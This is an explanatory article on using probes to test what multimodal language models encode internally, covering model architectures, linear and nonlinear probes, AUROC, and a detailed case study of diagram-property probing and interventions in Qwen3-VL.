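# Using probes to evaluate what large multimodal language models know internally

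## What is a probe, and what can it mean for a multimodal model to know something?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a larger neural network to test whether those states contain a particular piece of information. In work on multimodal language models, which accept images, video or sound along with text, that information is often something visible in a picture, such as the color of a traffic light or the number of legs on an animal. Ordinary evaluation grades the model's answer to a question, while probing examines the numbers the model computes in producing that answer. The two methods often give different results. Interpreting the differences requires some understanding of how these models process images and a careful definition of "know".

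### How an image and a question pass through the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The model replaces each token's number with a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. A stack of transformer layers then revises each vector using the others, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, a linear layer turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

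The same stack of layers also processes images. In the usual design, a vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and produces a vector for each, a projector converts these vectors to the format of word vectors, and a language decoder processes them as if they were words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the LLaVA model, used a single trainable matrix as the projector. In LLaVA-1.5, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the encoder turns an image into 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers, and the projector expands each to 5,120 numbers. The decoder processes the resulting vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the question's word vectors.

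The vector that the decoder holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). A prompt of 300 tokens therefore produces 10,800 hidden states, and a researcher can train a probe on any of them. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, each layer ℓ computes

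h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attn is attention, the step that brings in information from other tokens. MLP is a small network that works on each token separately, and h′_ℓ is the sum after the attention step. The running sum is called the residual stream. Since layers add to it, information an early layer added can still be there many layers later, whether or not any later step uses it.

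A token in the decoder can draw only on the tokens before it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that when the image precedes the question, as it usually does, the visual tokens cannot draw on the question, so their hidden states reflect the picture alone. A hidden state at the last token of the question can combine the picture, the question and whatever the model learned in training, so a probe there tests something different from a probe on the visual tokens.

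Newer models complicate this. Qwen3-VL first merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. It then adds features from three levels of the vision encoder to the hidden states of the first three decoder layers, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. This technique is called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the original version brought in extra tokens from higher-resolution crops, while Qwen's version keeps the same grid and number of tokens but takes them from other depths of the encoder and passes them through separate projectors. With either version, a probe may improve over the first few decoder layers because the encoder supplies new input there, rather than because of the decoder's own computation.

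### Models that take in images another way

Llama 3.2 Vision keeps the picture out of the token sequence. Meta, its developer, describes an adapter made of cross-attention layers, through which the text tokens draw on a separate set of image vectors. Flamingo had earlier added such layers to a frozen language model, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) recounts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that in Meta's Llama 3 family, a cross-attention layer follows every fourth ordinary layer, and the image encoder supplies 256 vectors for a 224-pixel image. Each vector is 7,680 numbers long because the encoder stacks features from five earlier layers onto the final ones. Speech, unlike images, enters these models as vectors in the token sequence.

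A cross-attention decoder has no visual tokens, so a probe has to read either the encoder's output or the hidden states of the text tokens, which contain nothing about the picture until the first cross-attention layer. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) studied both this design, in Llama 3.2 11B, and decoders that take visual tokens as input, in LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B.

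Chameleon instead converts images into tokens that share a vocabulary with text. *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon, describes a tokenizer that converts a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens drawn from 8,192 image codes. These codes sit in the same 65,536-entry vocabulary as the pieces of words, and one transformer processes both. This is early fusion in the sense used in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) applies the same term to LLaVA, so readers cannot tell from the term alone how a model takes in images. Other models, such as Fuyu and EVE, which *NeoMME* (2026) lists, feed image patches directly to the decoder and have no separate vision encoder to probe.

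A model's design affects where information about the picture ends up. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, gave several models photographs of animals from 100 classes. At each token position, they compared hidden states to find each photograph's 30 nearest neighbors and measured the share that showed the same class. In Chameleon-7B, this share rose above 0.4 at the token that marks the end of the image, while the ordinary image tokens gradually lost the information after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, the share stayed above 0.4 at the image tokens and fell below 0.1 at the end marker. A study that probed only the image tokens would underrate Chameleon, because most of the information it was looking for is at the end marker.

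### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wrote the probe as

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row of weights for each possible label, and b holds one more number per label. Wh + b gives a score for each label. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Training adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. The training problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The large model stays frozen. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without influencing what they measure. For a two-label probe on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, W and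 b together hold 4,098 numbers, while the model has about three billion.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and that training on pictures of traffic lights had produced the weights (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "green", with b equal to 0 and 1. The score for red is then h₁ and the score for green is h₂ + 1. The margin for red is h₁ − h₂ − 1, and the probe answers "red" whenever the margin is above zero. Six new pictures give these results:

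| Picture | True color | Hidden state | Margin for red | Probability of red | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | (3.0, 0.0) | 2.0 | 0.88 | red |
| B | red | (2.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.73 | red |
| C | red | (1.5, 1.0) | −0.5 | 0.38 | green |
| D | green | (2.0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 | red |
| E | green | (1.0, 1.0) | −1.0 | 0.27 | green |
| F | green | (0.5, 1.5) | −2.0 | 0.12 | green |

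The probe labels A, B, E and F correctly, so its accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. Guessing would give 50%.

AUROC, the other common measure, depends only on the ranking of the scores, not on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here a red light) scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Three red and three green lights make nine pairs. A and B outscore every green light, which accounts for six pairs. C outscores E and F but not D, which adds two. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. It is higher than the accuracy because the scores rank the lights better than the cut-off separates them. Moving the cut-off from zero to −0.75 would leave only D wrong and raise the accuracy to 5/6, but the AUROC would stay the same.

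AUROC also helps when one label is rare. If 95 of 100 lights are green, a probe that gives every picture the same low score for red reaches 95% accuracy. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, because ties count as half.

### From layer probes to multimodal models

Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers, including ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories. A probe on its raw input was wrong 99% of the time, and the error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last layer they list. The error fell because the information became more accessible, not because there was more of it, since a layer can lose information about the picture but cannot add any. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to run away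 only from the photograph. They also found a reason to be cautious about high probe scores. In an untrained network for handwritten digits, the random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Researchers on language had started slightly earlier, studying word vectors in 2015 and soon whole sentences. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, built ten tasks for vectors that each represent a sentence. In one task, the probe had to tell whether the main verb was in the present or the past tense, and no verb form in the test sentences had occurred as a target in training. A plain average of word vectors, which discards word order, did very well because the main verb's tense was also the majority tense of the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences. A probe could therefore succeed without any record of which verb was the main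 one.

Belinkov (2021) reviewed this work in *Probing Classifiers* and found its conclusions less rigorous than its methods. Researchers had taken a high score as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these terms, and some had taken a low score as proof that the information was absent. Others had used control tasks with arbitrary labels to show that a probe can score well by memorizing. Belinkov's main objection was that the probe and the model are separate systems. A probe's success shows that the model's hidden states correlate with a property, but not whether the model uses that property.

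The same method and the same objection apply to multimodal models, which have more places to put a probe. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), which is typical of recent work, probed models such as LLaVA-1.5 7B for properties of diagrams, at each layer and each image position. A linear probe could recover every property from a single hidden state in the vision encoder, and the signals were still present at the image positions of the language decoder.

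### Three things that go by the name of knowledge

If a model is shown a photograph of a blue banana and asked what color it is, one thing it might know is that this banana is blue. That information is in the image, and the labels for a probe come from looking at the picture.

A model may also know that bananas are yellow, a fact it learned in training and that the photograph does not contain. For text models, the traditional test is to have the model complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But *Defining Knowledge* (2024) points out that a model's completions can change when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, so it is unclear what a correct completion shows. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024) used a probe that estimates, from one hidden state for a named entity, how much the model knows about that entity.

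A probe can also test for information about whether the model's own answer is reliable. The label then depends on the model as well as on the banana. The same photograph of a blue banana is labeled "wrong" for a model that answers "yellow" and "right" for one that answers "blue". A probe may predict such errors well without indicating the correct color.

The same hidden states can encode both the content of an image and learned facts. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures in which a familiar feature appears an unusual number of times. At every decoder layer, a probe (a small nonlinear network) estimated the count from the last token of the prompt. Both the true count and the usual count were decodable over many layers, but the late layers increasingly favored the usual one. In 49.8% of the cases where the 3B Qwen model answered with the usual count,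 and 62.5% for the 7B model, the probe had given the true count more than half of its probability at earlier layers where it was over 90% accurate on new examples. A probing study of counting therefore has to specify whether it is testing for the true count or the usual one.

Whether any of this counts as knowledge is disputed. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes a model's knowing something from people's learning it through the model. The second is possible even if the model's internal states are not states of knowledge, just as a botanist can work out a tree's age from its rings although the tree knows nothing. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) is more favorable to probes. On theories that treat mental representation as carrying information, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a stricter standard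 from the philosopher Harding, who requires both that the activations carry information about a property and that the system use that information to perform its task.

### Decodable, used, expressed

Harding's added requirement matters in practice. Veikherman and colleagues begin with a picture of a red traffic light that a model calls green. The redness is decodable if a probe can recover it from the model's hidden states. It is used if changing it inside the model during a run would change the answer. It is expressed if the model calls the light red. We can't tell from the wrong answer alone whether the redness was ever decodable.

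If a probe recovers red, the information may still never have reached the steps that choose the answer, or it may have reached them and been outweighed by something else. Distinguishing these cases requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the hidden states. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) found that the middle layers of three models encoded answers the models did not give, and reported that this encoding was correlational, not causal, at the level of whole layers.

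A stronger trace in the hidden states also does not make the right answer more likely. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) measured how far a model's hidden state moves when an ordinary picture is replaced by an altered one, such as a blue banana. Across 3,451 pairs of model and sample, the size of this shift predicted success with an AUROC of 0.528, barely above guessing. The measure is crude because it registers any difference between the two pictures, not only the color. But the paper also found that when a model answered "yellow", its hidden state encoded "blue" almost as strongly as when it answered correctly.

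A model may also answer "red" correctly when the probe finds nothing, because the model guessed or because the probe was too weak. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) notes that its own probes work on an average over all patches, so a poor score does not prove that the individual patches lack the information. It cites earlier work in which a quadratic probe, which multiplies vector components in pairs, decoded from individual patch vectors whether two patches belong to the same object. A claim that information is "decodable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of probe and the hidden states used.

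## How does a probing study work from start to finish?

A probing study needs labeled pictures, a choice of hidden states, a probe and a way to score it. Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds also requires an intervention. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, by Haruto Yoshida and six colleagues, includes all of these and mainly studies Qwen3-VL 8B. Vision-language models tend to recognize the shapes in a diagram but misread the arrows between them. The researchers wanted to know whether the hidden states lack the information about arrows or contain it but the model doesn't use it.

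Earlier work suggested that vision models might not encode how the parts of a diagram are connected. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2024) found in *How Well Do Vision Models Encode Diagram Attributes?* that vision models could distinguish node colors, node shapes and edge colors but had trouble with the pattern of connections. In *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025), linear probes on standard image encoders identified an arrow's direction with roughly chance accuracy. After further training on diagrams, probe accuracy for one of the encoders reached 86%.

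### The diagrams and the model's answers

The researchers generated their own diagrams, which gave them exact labels and let them vary one property independently of the others. Each diagram has five nodes, which are colored shapes marked with letters, and some of the nodes are connected by arrows ("edges"). The questions cover 11 properties, most of them about node A or the edge between A and B. For the "multi-hop path" property, the task is to tell whether one can get from A to B by following arrows. For node count, several nodes are marked with the letter A and the task is to count them.

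Each collection has 100 diagrams for each possible label. The 11 properties have 49 labels in total, so each collection has 4,900 diagrams, but a property with two labels has only 200 of them.

Before training any probes, the researchers put the questions to the model, with the possible answers listed:

| Property | Labels | Chance (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node color | 8 | 12.5 | 95.5 |
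| Node shape | 5 | 20 | 78.4 |
| Incoming edges at A | 5 | 20 | 53.7 |
| Outgoing edges at A | 5 | 20 | 40.6 |
| Edge color | 8 | 12.5 | 80.6 |
| Edge style (solid or dashed) | 2 | 50 | 85.7 |
| Edge existence | 2 | 50 | 81.2 |
| Edge direction | 2 | 50 | 53.9 |
| Multi-hop path | 2 | 50 | 55.9 |
| Node count | 5 | 20 | 78.7 |
| Edge count | 5 | 20 | 83.8 |

The model could usually tell that an edge existed and what color it was, but it did little better than guessing when asked which way the edge pointed. An answer counted as correct if it contained the label. Under a literal reading of that rule, "not exist" would also count as correct when the label is "exist", so the scores for edge existence and multi-hop path may be too high.

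### Which hidden states to read

The researchers probed for the direction of the edge's arrow at every layer of Qwen3-VL, in the vision encoder, the visual tokens in the language decoder and the tokens of the question. If they had probed only the vision encoder, they would have concluded that this direction was barely decodable anywhere in the model.

They also read each position separately. Studies of text-only models often choose differently. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used only the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared the last token with an average over tokens and chose the average. The best choice can depend on the amount of data. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the last token was best with 100 labeled examples, but with 10,000, a learned weighting of the last several positions lowered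 the probe's error by 0.025 to 0.046. The best layer in that work was 64% to 80% of the way through the model, so a study that reads only the final layer can miss a lot of information.

Averaging across a diagram's patches would be a poor way to find one node's color, because most patches show something else. It would work better for a count, which was decodable almost everywhere. Averaging has the advantage of giving one score per layer, while reading every position gives hundreds, some of which will be high by luck.

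### The training data and a shortcut

In the training diagrams, the nodes are placed at random, which keeps the probe from associating a label with a position in the picture. Each test diagram uses one of several fixed layouts that do not appear in training. Because the layouts are fixed, the researchers can map the probe's accuracy across the image. For example, if node A is always at the bottom right, they can compare accuracy at the patch that covers it with accuracy at every other patch. The colors, shapes and letters are the same as in training, so the test does not measure how well the probe would work on hand-drawn diagrams.

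In pilot runs, the probes reached 100% accuracy on some patches for every property because they relied on a shortcut. For node color, they output the color of whatever patch they were given, whether or not it belonged to node A.

Training rewards a probe for answering with the color visible in its patch, even when the probe cannot tell which node is A. Suppose a patch shows part of a red node, and the colors of the five nodes are independent. The red node has a 1/5 chance of being A. If it is not A, then A still has a 1/8 chance of being red. The total chance that A is red is therefore 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/8, or 30%, while each of the other seven colors has a 10% chance, so the probe does best by answering "red". In the test diagrams, one patch always covers node A, and answering with the visible color is always correct for that patch.

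The researchers removed the shortcut by adding an equal number of training diagrams in which the target does not exist, labeled ⊥ for "target absent". The red patch now goes with the label "red" 15% of the time and with "absent" about 50% of the time, so the probe can no longer do well by just naming the color. To answer "red", it needs some sign in the hidden state that this is node A.

### The probe and its score

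The probe is the linear one described earlier, with one extra label:

ŷ = argmax over 𝒴 ∪ {⊥} of (W h_{l,t} + b)

Here h_{l,t} is the hidden state at layer l and position t, 𝒴 is the set of labels, and argmax returns the label with the highest score. W has nine rows for node color and three for edge direction.

Each layer has one probe for all image positions, so every diagram supplies many training examples. For the question, each token has its own probe at each layer. A question-token probe for edge direction has only 400 training diagrams, half of them without the target, and its input has thousands of components. *From Behavior to Mechanism* warns that such a probe can fit its training data perfectly even if there is no signal, so only its accuracy on new data is informative. The researchers set aside 10% of the training data to choose the learning rate, the batch size and the best training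 pass, and did not use the test layouts for these choices.

They summarized each layer of image positions with a maximum:

MaxAcc_l = mean over d of ( max over t of acc_{l,t}(d) )

Here d is one of the fixed layouts, and acc_{l,t}(d) is the probe's accuracy on the diagrams with that layout. Suppose two layouts and three positions give accuracies of 0.52, 0.60 and 0.48 in one layout and 0.57, 0.49 and 0.50 in the other. MaxAcc would be the average of 0.60 and 0.57, or 0.585, although the average of all six accuracies is only 0.527. MaxAcc takes the maximum separately for each layout because node A moves between layouts, and the best position moves with it.

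The researchers called a property decodable at a position if the accuracy there was above 1/|𝒴|, which is 50% for two labels and 12.5% for eight.

### Where each property became decodable

Node properties and counts became decodable in the vision encoder, and accuracy rose with depth. The color and shape of node A were decodable mainly from the patches around it. In the later layers, the counts were decodable from nearly every patch, including empty background. Accuracy for edge properties stayed close to the threshold throughout the encoder.

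When probes read the visual tokens, their accuracy was almost the same before and after the projector and across the decoder's layers. For most properties, accuracy rose sharply at the question tokens that name the target, such as the "A" in "What color is node A?". Edge direction also became clearly decodable at these tokens, although the model's answers about it were near chance. Probes for multi-hop path scored only slightly above the threshold, over a wide range of layers.

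The decoder receives the picture only through the encoder's output, so the information about edge direction that turns up in the question's tokens must already have been in that output. It was hard to find there presumably because it was spread over several patches, or encoded in a way that a weighted sum cannot pick up.

The pattern was broadly similar in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Gemma 3 4B, though Gemma's accuracy was lower on some properties. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, however, background patches gave higher accuracy than the patches on the nodes, which matters when choosing positions to probe.

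### How good can the best position look by luck?

The threshold is lenient. With two labels, there are 200 test diagrams per layout, and about 47% of probes that guess would score above 50%. The accuracy of such a probe has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so a probe at a single position chosen in advance would have to score above 56% to be significant at the usual 5% level.

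The best of many positions will do better still. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution. On average it lies about

(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the picture fills a grid of 16 by 16 positions, so that n is 256. The formula gives 2.82, and 2.82 × 3.54 is 10 points. If none of the hidden states contained anything about the arrow, the best position would still be expected to score 60%. Properties with more labels also have more test diagrams, so luck adds less:

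| Labels | Test diagrams per layout | Chance (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Expected best of 256 guessing positions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 3.5 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 500 | 20 | 1.8 | 25.1 |
| 8 | 800 | 12.5 | 1.2 | 15.8 |

Averaging over layouts does not remove this bonus, because MaxAcc takes the maximum first, but it does make the 60% more stable from one run to the next. The best of 256 positions would need an accuracy of about 62.5% to be significant at the 5% level.

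This is a problem when comparing probes with answers, because the model gets one attempt at each question while the probe is scored at its best position. A model that guessed, and whose hidden states contained nothing relevant, would still appear to have a probe-response gap of ten points.

The real bonus in this study is probably smaller, because neighboring patches have similar hidden states and chance tends to raise or lower their probes' scores together. If the 256 positions behaved like ten independent ones, the expected best score would be 55.5%.

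The "absent" label also helps because a probe that has learned nothing will often predict it, and that prediction is always wrong, since every test diagram contains the target. If the probes at all positions had been choosing at random between forward and backward, about 47% of positions would have passed the threshold for edge direction. In the encoder layers that feed the decoder, only 0.6% passed for edge direction and 9.0% for multi-hop path. On a grid of 256, that is one or two positions for direction and 23 for the path. Even if all of these passed by luck, only about twice as many positions had probes choosing at random between the two real labels, and the best of those would be expected to reach about 53% accuracy for direction and 58% for the path.

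So a best score in the fifties is little evidence that a two-label property is decodable from the encoder. The evidence for edge direction comes from the question's tokens, where accuracy jumped at the words that name the two nodes. One would expect a jump there, and chance is unlikely to produce one at those words. The evidence for multi-hop path is much weaker. Its accuracy was slightly above the threshold at many layers, but each layer builds on the previous layer's hidden states and is tested on the same diagrams, so a lucky result at one layer is likely to recur at the next.

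One way to deal with this is to shuffle the labels, repeat the whole procedure many times, and record the best score each time. The best score with the real labels then has to beat these shuffled scores. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex*, which decodes what people are looking at from brain recordings, corrected for its many tests this way. Another way is to choose the best position on half of the diagrams with a given layout and measure its accuracy on the other half. The correction is sometimes small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) chose among 12 layers of text-only models on separate data, and found that simply taking the best layer would have raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019. There are far fewer chances for a lucky high score among 12 layers than among 256 positions.

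### Replacing the hidden states

To test whether the model uses the information the probes found, the researchers erased that information. At every encoder position where the probe's accuracy was above the threshold, they replaced the hidden state with the mean of the hidden states at the remaining positions in the same picture. Because DeepStack also feeds the decoder from encoder layers 8, 16 and 24, they made the replacement at those layers as well as at the encoder's final output. Then they asked the model the question again. As a control, they replaced the hidden states at the same number of randomly chosen positions.

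| Property | No change (%) | High-accuracy positions replaced (%) | Random positions replaced (%) | Share of positions replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node color | 91.4 | 11.7 | 83.4 | 19.1 |
| Node shape | 76.6 | 20.4 | 73.6 | 17.3 |
| Incoming edges | 40.3 | 26.5 | 36.8 | 27.7 |
| Outgoing edges | 34.7 | 27.7 | 34.3 | 22.9 |
| Edge color | 57.3 | 32.1 | 53.8 | 16.8 |
| Edge style | 73.5 | 68.1 | 72.3 | 9.4 |
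| Edge existence | 69.6 | 69.4 | 68.6 | 3.5 |
| Edge direction | 49.3 | 48.8 | 50.3 | 0.6 |
| Multi-hop path | 58.3 | 57.0 | 57.1 | 9.0 |
| Node count | 40.3 | 25.7 | 31.8 | 89.6 |

Some of the scores without any change are well below the answer accuracies given earlier (for node count, 40.3% against 78.7%), so the useful comparison is within each row.

Accuracy on node color and node shape fell to chance, while random replacement lowered accuracy by at most 8 points. The model clearly depends on those positions, but less clearly on the color signal itself, because replacing them also removes everything else there, including the letter that identifies node A.

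For some properties, the test could not have found much. Accuracy on edge direction was already at chance, so it had no room to fall. For edge existence, the researchers suggest that the model may rely on information that is not linearly encoded, which is possible, but they also replaced only 3.5% of the positions and left the rest of the picture intact. For node count, the control replaced a random 89.6% of the positions, which includes about nine-tenths of the high-accuracy ones, so it was nearly the same experiment as the main test.

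The researchers could not test edge count this way, because every position passed the threshold, leaving none from which to compute a mean. Instead, they replaced the half of the positions where accuracy was highest, one layer at a time. At the last encoder layer, this lowered the model's accuracy from 83.8% to 50.4%, while replacing a random half lowered it only to 72.1%. At the last decoder layer, it had no effect, because no later layer could carry information from the visual tokens to the answer.

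### Teaching the model to use what it has

The intervention left the main question open for edge direction, but fine-tuning offers another way to approach it. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL on 4,900 new diagrams with LoRA, which adjusts a model through small added matrices. When they trained only the language decoder, accuracy on edge direction rose from 53.9% to 70.8%. The vision encoder had not changed, so its output must have contained enough information about direction to support the improvement.

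The multi-hop path score rose only from 55.9% to 59.1%. When the researchers also trained the encoder, the score reached 68.0%, while edge direction gained just two more points. This fits the weak probe results for the path, since the original encoder may not have supplied much of what the decoder needed.

The probe scores hardly changed after fine-tuning. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learned to use signals it already had, but they note that the probes may have missed nonlinear changes.

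A model may fail to use such a signal because it was rarely trained to do so. The researchers searched the text of LLaVA-1.5's training data and found descriptions of an arrow's direction in 161 of 558,128 pre-training samples and 646 of 665,298 instruction samples. They did not check Qwen3-VL's training data.

### Do the results hold for flowcharts?

The researchers repeated the probing for ten of the 11 properties on more realistic pictures, using flowcharts from the FlowVQA dataset. The target was usually the node labeled "Return True" or its connection to "End". They edited the flowcharts to produce 100 pictures per label. In the training set, they also shuffled the other nodes' labels and varied their shapes to prevent new shortcuts.

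As in the synthetic diagrams, node properties were decodable near the target and counts were decodable over much of the picture. But all the edge properties now passed the threshold in the vision encoder, whereas most had not in the synthetic diagrams. In the question's tokens, edge direction and edge existence were decodable only in the middle layers, whereas in the synthetic diagrams they had remained decodable through the last layer. The researchers mention the wordier labels, higher resolution and more varied layouts as possible causes of these differences.

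Luck may also have contributed to the encoder result. Higher resolution means more patches, so there are more chances for one of them to pass. The test pictures also come from very few flowcharts. For most properties, they are all edited versions of a single flowchart. For the counts, there is one flowchart per label, so the 400 test pictures are versions of just four flowcharts, with different colors and line styles. If a probe at some patch gave every version of a flowchart the same label, it would get at least three of the four flowcharts right by guessing about 5% of the time. Among hundreds of patches, quite a few could score 75% or more without containing any information about the count.

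## Which kinds of probe and other readouts are in use?

Yoshida and colleagues used only linear probes in their diagram study, which may be why they found so little information about arrows in the vision encoder. Other readouts can detect other kinds of signal. Some learn from labeled examples, as a linear probe does. Others work without labels and turn a hidden state into words or features, which the researcher must then interpret.

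| Readout | What the researcher supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labeled examples | A label, from a weighted sum |
| Small neural network | Labeled examples, usually more of them | A label, from more complex patterns |
| Difference in means | Two contrasting sets of examples | A direction in the space of hidden states |
| One probe per attention head | Labeled examples | A map of the heads that separate the labels |
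| Graph probe | Labeled examples | A label, from correlations between components |
| Logit lens | Nothing beyond the model | A score for every token in the vocabulary |
| Tuned lens | Unlabeled text | The same, after a learned correction |
| LatentLens | A large collection of sentences | Words in context with similar hidden states |
| Jacobian lens | About 1,000 prompts | Words the hidden state tends to bring about |
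| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabeled hidden states | A short list of active features |
| Natural language autoencoder | Unlabeled hidden states and two copies of the model | A written description |

### Linear probes and small neural networks

A linear probe can only weight and add the components of a hidden state. Suppose a picture shows two traffic lights. The first component, h₁, is 1 if the left light is red and −1 if it is green, and h₂ encodes the right light in the same way. The lights match at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and differ at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the matching pairs from the others, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, even though the hidden state contains all the information needed. A small neural network can get all four right, because its first layer can detect "both red" and "both green" and its next layer can combine the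 two.

A neural-network probe has far more weights to adjust than a linear one. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) read hidden states of 4,096 numbers with networks whose layers had 2,048, 512 and 128 units. For a choice among eight colors, such a network has about 9.5 million weights, while a linear probe would have 32,776. They chose networks because a linear probe misses some of the information in very small inputs, the smallest of which had two numbers. The extra weights make a high score harder to interpret, since the probe may have computed much of the answer itself.

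### Difference in means

This method involves no fitting at all. The researcher averages the hidden states for red lights, averages those for green lights and subtracts:

w = mean(h | red) − mean(h | green)

The result is a direction, w. Multiplying each component of a new hidden state by the matching component of w and adding the products gives a score for how far that state lies toward red.

Suppose h₁ reflects both the color of the light and the brightness of the photograph, while h₂ reflects brightness alone. On average, h₁ is one unit higher for red lights, and h₂ is the same for both colors. Within each color, both components follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The difference in means is (1, 0), which is the effect of color on the hidden state. A probe that uses this direction, with a cut-off halfway between the averages, labels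 69% of pictures correctly. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe with two labels, would give a direction close to (1, −0.9). This subtracts most of the brightness and raises the accuracy to 87%.

stefanhex, in *stefanhex's shortform*, a series of forum posts, draws this lesson from an earlier paper on true and false statements: logistic regression makes the better probe even though its direction is a less faithful picture of the feature. The difference matters for interventions. Adding (1, 0) to a hidden state changes only the color, while adding (1, −0.9) also makes the picture look darker to the rest of the model.

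Difference in means fails when the two averages are equal. In the example of the two traffic lights, the matching pairs and the differing pairs both average (0, 0), so their difference gives no direction.

### One probe for each attention head

The attention step in each layer has several heads that work in parallel. The layer then mixes their outputs, so a probe on the hidden state can't show which head supplied a piece of information. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate logistic-regression probe on each head's output before the mixing. They probed two video models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2.5-VL, using EgoToM, a set of first-person videos with multiple-choice questions about a person's goals, beliefs and next actions.

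One set of probes had to distinguish an ordinary video from a copy that the researchers had subtly altered to make the model answer wrongly. Probes on many attention heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, spread across its layers, could do this. For another set, the researchers kept the video the same and paired the question with either the correct answer or a wrong one. The heads whose probes could tell correct answers from wrong ones were mostly in the middle layers, and the distinction was weaker in later layers.

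A head can detect that a video has been tampered with without encoding anything about anyone's goals, so the first result is weak evidence about what the model knows. The second result is more relevant, but a probe might also succeed because correct answers tend to be worded differently from incorrect ones. Probing heads one at a time can also miss information spread across several heads. With hundreds of heads, some will score well by chance, as some image positions did in the diagram study.

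Liu and colleagues used the probes mainly to choose which heads to change. To make the model rely more on the video, they shifted the most sensitive heads along the difference in means between ordinary and altered videos. The wrong answers were too varied for a single direction, so they grouped them into clusters and trained an encoder to find a direction from each cluster toward the right answer.

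### Graph probes

He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, disregard the values in the hidden states and look only at which components rise and fall together. For each image and question, they take one layer's hidden states for all the tokens. Each component, or "neuron", then has one value per token, and the researchers compute the correlation between every two neurons:

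W_ij = corr(H_i, H_j)

Here H_i is the list of values for neuron i. The strongest correlations, at most 20% of the total, become the links of a graph. A graph neural network gives each neuron a vector, updates that vector using those of linked neurons, and predicts a label from the average and maximum of the vectors over all neurons.

Correlation does not depend on a neuron's average level. If a red light added the same vector to every token's hidden state, the graph would not change, although a linear probe would easily find the color. A graph probe is better suited to properties that affect how tokens differ from one another.

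The number of objects in a scene may be such a property. On CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, the graph network was more accurate than a linear probe for InternVL3-1B (0.993 against 0.980), Qwen2.5-VL-3B (0.963 against 0.920) and LLaVA-1.5 7B (0.679 against 0.602). Over six test sets and three models, the graph network was more accurate in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involved LLaVA. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, neither probe's accuracy was above 0.34.

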